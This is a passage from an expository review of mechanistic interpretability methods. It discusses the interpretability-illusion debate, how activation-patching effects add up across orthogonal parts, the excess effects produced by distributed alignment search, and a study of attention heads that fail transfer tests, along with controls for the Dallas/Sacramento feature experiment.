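Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can fit this definition, so researchers looking for illusions may reject explanations that Makelov, Lange and Nanda would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how the original experiments trained and evaluated their directions.

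The two-coordinate example illustrates the objection to the definition. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) on A and (−1, −1) on B. The diagonal is now the correct direction, and copying it has the same effect as copying everything. Yet it still splits into a coordinate that later layers ignore and one that they read. Few real directions will line up perfectly with what later layers read, so having a disconnected part can't be a fault in itself. The test should be whether the part that affects the output varies on ordinary prompts.

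*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) returned to the dispute, using the effect of copying the whole activation as a reference point. It proves that if the activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole, at least for small changes. The example above follows this rule, since +1 and −1 add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

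This happens often in published work. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that copying it produces the desired answer. On one benchmark, it typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Some researchers had taken such scores as a sign that the method isolates the concept especially well.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the training objective causes most of the excess. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training tilts the direction towards whatever moves the output most. For one pair of prompts, let $\theta$ be the angle between the change in the activation and the direction that the output reads. For small changes, their result implies that the best single direction can exceed the whole by a factor of

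$$\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2\cos\theta}$$

when $\theta$ is below 90°. At 60° the factor is 1.5, and at about 78° it is 3. When they trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole input instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared.

The excess appeared even in the last activation before the output, where only normalization and the final matrix remain. No later layers could contain an unused circuit, so an oversized effect doesn't by itself show that the intervention has activated one. It also doesn't show that the direction is a good one. Inside the network, the trained directions also had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing where later attention heads attended. Tests of attribution graphs usually freeze attention, which prevents effects of this kind.

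Dictionary features aren't trained to change the output, so this problem should affect them less. But a researcher who tries many features, layers and strengths and reports the largest effect is also selecting for changes to the output. Copying the whole activation would help check for this. In the Dallas experiment, for example, the researchers could copy the complete MLP outputs from the Oakland prompt at the same layers and positions, and compare the effect with that of injecting only the California features at their strength on that prompt. If the features moved the answer towards "Sacramento" much more than the complete outputs did, part of their effect would come from how the researchers chose them.

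### Moving a computation to another prompt

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence, on the reasonable assumption that a component that passes many tests has the role they give it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this assumption on attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, comparisons, dates and clock times. Quirke distinguishes four properties:

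- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the requested operation from the head's activation.
- **Reversal:** restoring the head's own activation repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** copying the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the operation from the original prompt.

Five heads in a Qwen model seemed to be involved in adding and subtracting times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, which looks like a successful transfer.

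But when Quirke copied the activation from another prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, the score rose by 1.338. The head was carrying something general about the prompt, which raised the scores of many candidate answers together, rather than carrying "add" from one prompt to the other. Every head or group of heads that Quirke lists as tested for transfer failed that test, although each had passed the other three.

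These failures don't prove that the models lack a portable representation of the operation. Quirke tested the method with a direction already known to work and raised a Qwen model's success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that didn't state the task. The same direction couldn't override a prompt that explicitly asked for something else, and the failed transfers had attempted that kind of override. An override did work in a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, but only in one of three training runs. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

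Attention heads are much coarser than dictionary features, so the failure rate may not carry over, but the controls do. Replacing Texas features with California features is also a transfer between prompts, and it succeeded in that the answer changed to "Sacramento". One of Quirke's controls would test whether the features represent the state or only the answer. The researcher would take features from a prompt whose answer is also "Sacramento" but which doesn't ask for a capital, such as a question about where the Kings basketball team plays, and inject them into the Dallas prompt at the same place. If they produced "Sacramento" just as reliably, the original substitution would be much weaker evidence for a separate step in which the network identifies the state.
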